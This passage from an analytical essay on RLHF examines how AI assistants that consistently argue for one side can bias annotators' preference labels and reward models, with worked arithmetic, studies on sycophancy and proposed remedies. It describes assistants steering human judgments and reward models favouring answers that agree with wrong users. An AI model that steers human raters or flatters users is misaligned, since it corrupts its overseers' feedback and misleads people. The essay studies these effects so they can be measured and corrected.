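Wu's figures may understate the harm of a five-point effect, because Wu swapped labels at random, whereas an assistant that always argues for firm answers consistently pushes labels toward those answers. By Wu's figures, the effect looks almost harmless. If nobody reacts against the assistant, a shift from 50% to 55% means that 5% of labels changed, half the smallest share that Wu swapped.

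Suppose 45% of unassisted annotators prefer the firm answer in a pair and 55% prefer the open one. If 10% of all labels are randomly swapped, the firm answer's share becomes 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 46%, and a model trained on those labels learns a slightly weaker preference for the open answer. If an assistant instead persuades 10% of all annotators to switch from the open answer to the firm one, the firm answer's share rises to 55%, and the model learns the opposite preference. More data would help the model recover the original ranking from randomly swapped labels, but would strengthen the wrong ranking when the assistant has shifted the majority.

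Much of the research suggesting that reward models tolerate noisy labels tested errors with no consistent direction. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found reward models fairly robust to random label swaps, although their confidence fell. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports stable performance under what it calls systematic shifts, but those shifts moved ratings up or down one level with equal probability. Neither result shows that a reward model is robust to errors from an assistant that always favors the same kind of answer.

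Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out how a steady push affects training. Their subject is stress among annotators, and they offer a hypothesis, not evidence that the effect occurs, but the arithmetic also applies to assistance. If a fraction *f* of labels comes from affected annotators and the influence raises the probability of choosing the firm answer by δ, the average shifts by *f* × δ. In the invented table above, an assistant arguing for firm answers raised their share by 10 points compared with neutral facts. If it helped with 30% of the labels, the average would rise by three points, say from 50% to 53%. A perfectly fitted reward model would then score the firm answer higher by

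$$\Delta r = \log\frac{0.53}{0.47} - \log\frac{0.50}{0.50} \approx 0.12$$

Developers who train a language model on these scores usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the firm answer by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the two answers start out equally likely, the firm answer's probability rises to only 53% when λ is 1, but to about 77% when λ is 0.1. Real training won't match this formula exactly, but a three-point push could be trivial for one developer and serious for another.

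In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a related result about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A bias can make agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones only through pairs that contain one of each. The same logic is a reason to build the experiment around pairs with one firm and one open answer, since AI help in choosing between two firm answers can't make a reward model favor firmness in general.

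They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a false answer or challenged a correct one. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the models gave a higher average score to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected the user. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The direction of the bias in the scores therefore predicted whether larger samples would increase or reduce agreement.

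Researchers could measure such a push directly by training a separate reward model on each assisted group's labels and comparing how the two models score firm and open answers to the same new questions. The models might have nearly equal accuracy and still favor opposite kinds of answer. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a similar measure, the framing gap, which is the difference between a model's ratings of the same text when the user says they like it and when they say they dislike it.

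The test labels should come from people who worked without the assistant. Wu's test set kept its original labels, so the corrupted models lost at least a little accuracy. If assisted annotators label the test set, a reward model could score better by learning how the assistant influenced their choices.

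## Should labels shaped by an assistant be discarded?

Even if an experiment shows that an assistant constructed an annotator's preference, the resulting label may still be useful for training. Its usefulness also depends on what the annotator was supposed to contribute. For example, if a developer hires annotators to apply a house style, a preference for that style is useful even if an assistant created it an hour earlier.

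### What is the label for?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by Steve Coyne, distinguishes three roles that annotators can have.

In the extension model, annotators stand in for the developer, who has no time to judge every answer. They should choose as the developer would, and the developer can overrule them freely. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they treated less than 75% agreement with their own labels as a reason to reject an annotator.

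Under this model, it doesn't matter where a preference came from. An assistant that gives annotators the developer's taste is training them. Their labels are bad only if the assistant's taste differs from the developer's. The developer can check this by labeling a sample before seeing the assistant's advice.

In the evidence model, annotators know something the developer doesn't, so the developer has reason to listen even when they disagree. Their evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a medical guideline exists. If an annotator came to prefer answer B because of the word "lectures", that preference is not evidence about whether the guideline exists. A shared assistant can also make a group's evidence weaker while making each member more accurate. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 84% of the time. If an assistant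 raises each of them to 80% but they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

A developer may use labels to learn what a community thinks, such as whether it would find an answer offensive. Most users will read the answer without a critique beside it, so a preference that an annotator formed only because of the critique is poor evidence of what those users prefer. If the developer wants to know what people would prefer if they knew the facts, they could give annotators a neutral statement of the facts instead of a critique.

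In the authority model, annotators act as a small legislature, and their labels count because of who they are. Coyne thinks a lone annotator has no such authority. The group would have to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer would have to consent to its authority. Legislators often form their views while listening to advocates, so a label wouldn't be invalid just because the annotator formed the preference while using an assistant.

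But the group must be independent of the developer. Coyne argues that developers undermine this independence when they select annotators for agreement, calibrate them with worked examples or override them. A developer-supplied assistant that always argues for one side would seem to undermine it too. The developer could then present its own preference as the public's and appear to share responsibility for it.

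The smartphone example involves all three roles. Whether the guideline exists is a question of fact, and Coyne would leave the chatbot's tone mostly to the developer. Reasonable people disagree about how far a chatbot should defer to parents, so that question could fall under authority or extension. When an annotator marks B as better, that single label combines all of these judgments. Coyne recommends separating such questions and choosing annotators, instructions and voting rules to suit each one. A developer could then keep an assisted label about tone and reject the same annotator's label about deference.

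### The case for keeping the labels

If people construct their preferences when asked, unassisted labels are constructed too. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring such preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, and propose a "building code" for constructing them well. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* similarly argues against correcting people's choices to match their "purified" preferences, because people have no stable ranking to purify. On this view, an annotator who works alone has no better claim to be right than one who first hears good reasons.

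In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) deliberately used an assistant to help people construct preferences. In one study, 21 people judged whether a simulated agent that picked apples was behaving respectfully. A language model guessed which features they were relying on and suggested others, and several participants revised their idea of respect as a result. A language model then used each person's conversation to predict their judgments. Its accuracy, averaged over respectful and disrespectful cases, was 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars, and accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it.

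This support is weaker than it looks because participants labeled the test scenarios after the dialogue. The dialogue could have arbitrarily changed what someone meant by respect, and a model with access to it would still predict the new labels better than a model without it. Randomly varying which features the assistant suggests would show how much the labels depended on its suggestions.

A better reason to keep a constructed preference is that the annotator endorses it on reflection. Economists and lawyers have debated a similar standard for nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes judging nudges by whether they make people better off by their own judgment. In a passage quoted in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, he concedes that this is harder to apply when the nudge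 creates the preference, because people may be happy with the result whichever way they were nudged. According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), a blog summary of their exchange, Robert Sugden replied that context-dependent preferences can't determine which context to adopt.

Sugden's objection applies to labeling. If annotators who read the critique favoring A endorse A, and those who read the critique favoring B endorse B, their endorsements can't show which critique the developer should have used. Endorsement is much better evidence if the annotator has read both critiques.

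### The case against

The main argument against these labels is circularity. If the assistant is the model in training, or a closely related one, its suggestions help set the standard by which the developer will judge the model. Schroeder and colleagues showed that this can inflate test scores. GPT-4's measured performance rose after annotators had seen its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* points out that researchers who then cite high agreement between annotators as a sign of quality need to be confident that the model's judgments are more correct than people's. That is hard to establish on a subjective task.

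The same circularity can lock in a preference over several rounds of training. Suppose 45% of annotators prefer the firm answer when they work alone, and one in five follows whatever the assistant recommends. If the first assistant always recommends the firm answer, its share of the labels is

$$0.8 \times 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.56$$

A second assistant, trained to recommend whichever answer gets the most labels, would also recommend the firm one. Labels would again be 56% firm in the next round and in every round after it. If the first assistant had recommended the open answer, only 36% of labels would have been firm, and every later assistant would have recommended the open one. The first assistant's recommendation therefore determines what later assistants recommend, even though most people working alone prefer the open answer. In this example, that can happen whenever more than about 9% of annotators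 follow the assistant.

The result depends on each assistant always recommending the majority's choice. If each one recommended firm answers only as often as they appeared in the previous labels, their share would fall from 56% to 47% in the next round and then move back toward 45%.

Unassisted labels are valuable because they provide a check that the model didn't help to produce. They may be no purer than assisted labels, since layout, order and mood can shape them too. But those influences have no built-in connection to the model's taste, and developers can randomize some of them. This argument is weaker if the developer uses an unrelated assistant or one that presents both sides, and it hardly applies when an annotator learns a fact they can verify.

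### Can a better model of human error correct the labels?

A developer could keep all the labels and estimate the assistant's influence statistically. One simple way is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{firm}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d + bs)}}$$

Here *d* is how much higher the reward model scores the firm answer, *s* is 1 if the assistant argued for the firm answer and −1 if it argued for the open one, and *b* is the strength of the assistant's influence. In the invented experiment from the previous section, 60% of labels favored the firm answer when the assistant argued for it, and 40% did when the assistant argued for the open one. The formula fits these figures if *d* is 0 and *b* is about 0.41. It therefore predicts an even split without the assistant's influence, which matches the result from the group that read only the neutral facts.

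There is a good case for this approach. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that wrongly assuming people are rational can give worse estimates of their goals than ignoring their behavior. But with a correct model of people's errors, those errors can reveal more about what they want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) shows how to estimate preferences, false beliefs and biases together in a simple simulated world, though a few observations often fit several explanations.

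More data may not help if the assistant always takes the same side. If 60% of the labels are firm, the formula then gives only the sum of *d* and *b*, about 0.41. Annotators might prefer the firm answer and ignore the assistant (*d* = 0.41, *b* = 0), or they might prefer the open answer but be strongly swayed by the assistant toward the firm one (*d* = −0.41, *b* = 0.81).

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves more generally that any behavior is compatible with any set of goals, given a suitable account of how the person turns goals into actions. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because someone who pursues their goals behaves identically to someone who has the opposite goals and reliably defeats them, and the two explanations are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers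 need assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that observation alone can't supply. Randomizing which side the assistant takes lets researchers estimate *b*, but treating *b* as an error still assumes that the assistant's side is no reason to prefer an answer.

In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, a retitled version of their position paper, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to richer noise models if these represent systematic as well as random influences. But they argue that different kinds of response need different treatment, such as excluding or downweighting non-attitudes but training on genuine preferences.

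This seems right, because a noise model assumes a preference underneath the noise. That is true of compliance, where *b* measures how far the label departs from what the annotator wants. An annotator with a non-attitude has no preference to recover, but the formula still produces a value for *d*. If the preference was constructed, the assistant's influence is part of what the annotator now prefers, so subtracting it gives an average across two contexts, which may not be anyone's actual view.

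### What happened when researchers filtered annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues used the harm ratings in PluriHarms to test how much filtering can matter. They measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of the same person's ratings. They split the annotators at the median of this measure. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether the harm score was above 50.

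This is the source of the 18.6% of flipped majority judgments mentioned earlier, a figure that appears to combine two comparisons. Li and colleagues' appendix gives 17 flips when only the more consistent half voted, which is about 11% of the dataset's 150 prompts, and 11 flips when only the less consistent half did. Together these make 28 flips, or almost 19%. Ordinary data would probably produce fewer flips, because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts, aiming to draw 64% of them from the middle three of eleven harm levels.

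It isn't clear that the filter removed bad labels, since annotators who pay attention to severity can also vary a lot within a theme. The more consistent half also gave higher harm ratings, so the filter made the overall standard stricter. A developer using the extension model might welcome a stricter standard, but under the authority model the filter would amount to excluding voters partly because of how they vote.

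Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits such as age, education and politics barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't remove a whole demographic group. They leave open whether filtering or weighting improves reward models. Anyone testing this would have to decide whose labels to use as the standard, because labels from consistent annotators would favor the filtered model.

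### Choosing what to do with the labels

If labels stay the same when the assistant switches sides, and help makes them match an assigned preference more often, the developer has good reason to keep them. Other results would justify different choices:

| Choice | Result that would justify it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the labels | Labels follow the assistant, and the same people's unassisted answers look like coin flips | Loses mostly close calls |
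| Downweight them | Help causes more mistakes on known answers, equally in both directions | Doesn't remove a steady push |
| Ask again without help | People return to their own answers once the assistant is gone | Costs another label |
| Record the assistance | The effect varies between items or annotators, or nobody has measured it yet | Doesn't correct anything by itself |
| Use opposed assistants | The same facts lead to different labels, and the difference lasts | The average may not be anyone's view |

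A developer who excludes labels should remove all assisted labels on the affected kind of item, not just the ones that visibly changed. Suppose 50 of 100 annotators first choose the firm answer and 50 the open one, and a critique then persuades ten to switch from open to firm. Removing only those ten labels leaves 50 firm and 40 open, so the firm share is 56% instead of the original 50%.

Downweighting leaves a similar bias. In the earlier example, help with 30% of the labels raised the firm answer's share from 50% to 53%. Counting each assisted label as half a label reduces that share only to about 51.8%. Weights based on consistency could make the bias worse, because an annotator who always follows the same assistant can look perfectly consistent. Developers should therefore calculate these weights from unassisted work.

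Asking the same people to label again without the assistant works if they were only going along with it. If the assistant also influences how they judge new pairs, their unassisted labels will reflect that influence too, and the developer needs annotators who have never used the assistant.

Recording the assistance takes little enough effort that every project can do it. The record should include the assistant's version, its exact message, the side it supported and any answer the annotator gave beforehand. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly recommend publishing the results of consistency checks with a dataset so that later users can judge the dataset's validity. But later researchers can use the record to estimate the assistant's influence only if the side it supported varied or some annotators worked without it.

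The effects of opposed assistants cancel out only if the assistants are equally persuasive. If 70% of labels are firm after one critique and 42% after the other, the average of 56% may partly reflect the first critique's better writing. A group that reads only neutral facts would help reveal such an imbalance.

Developers can also show both critiques to every annotator, in random order. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* suggests that offering alternative ideas, instead of a single set of suggestions, may make annotators' labels less uniform. This takes longer per pair, but it lets annotators consider both sides before they choose. If they still split evenly, the developer can record a tie and train the reward model to score the two answers about equally.
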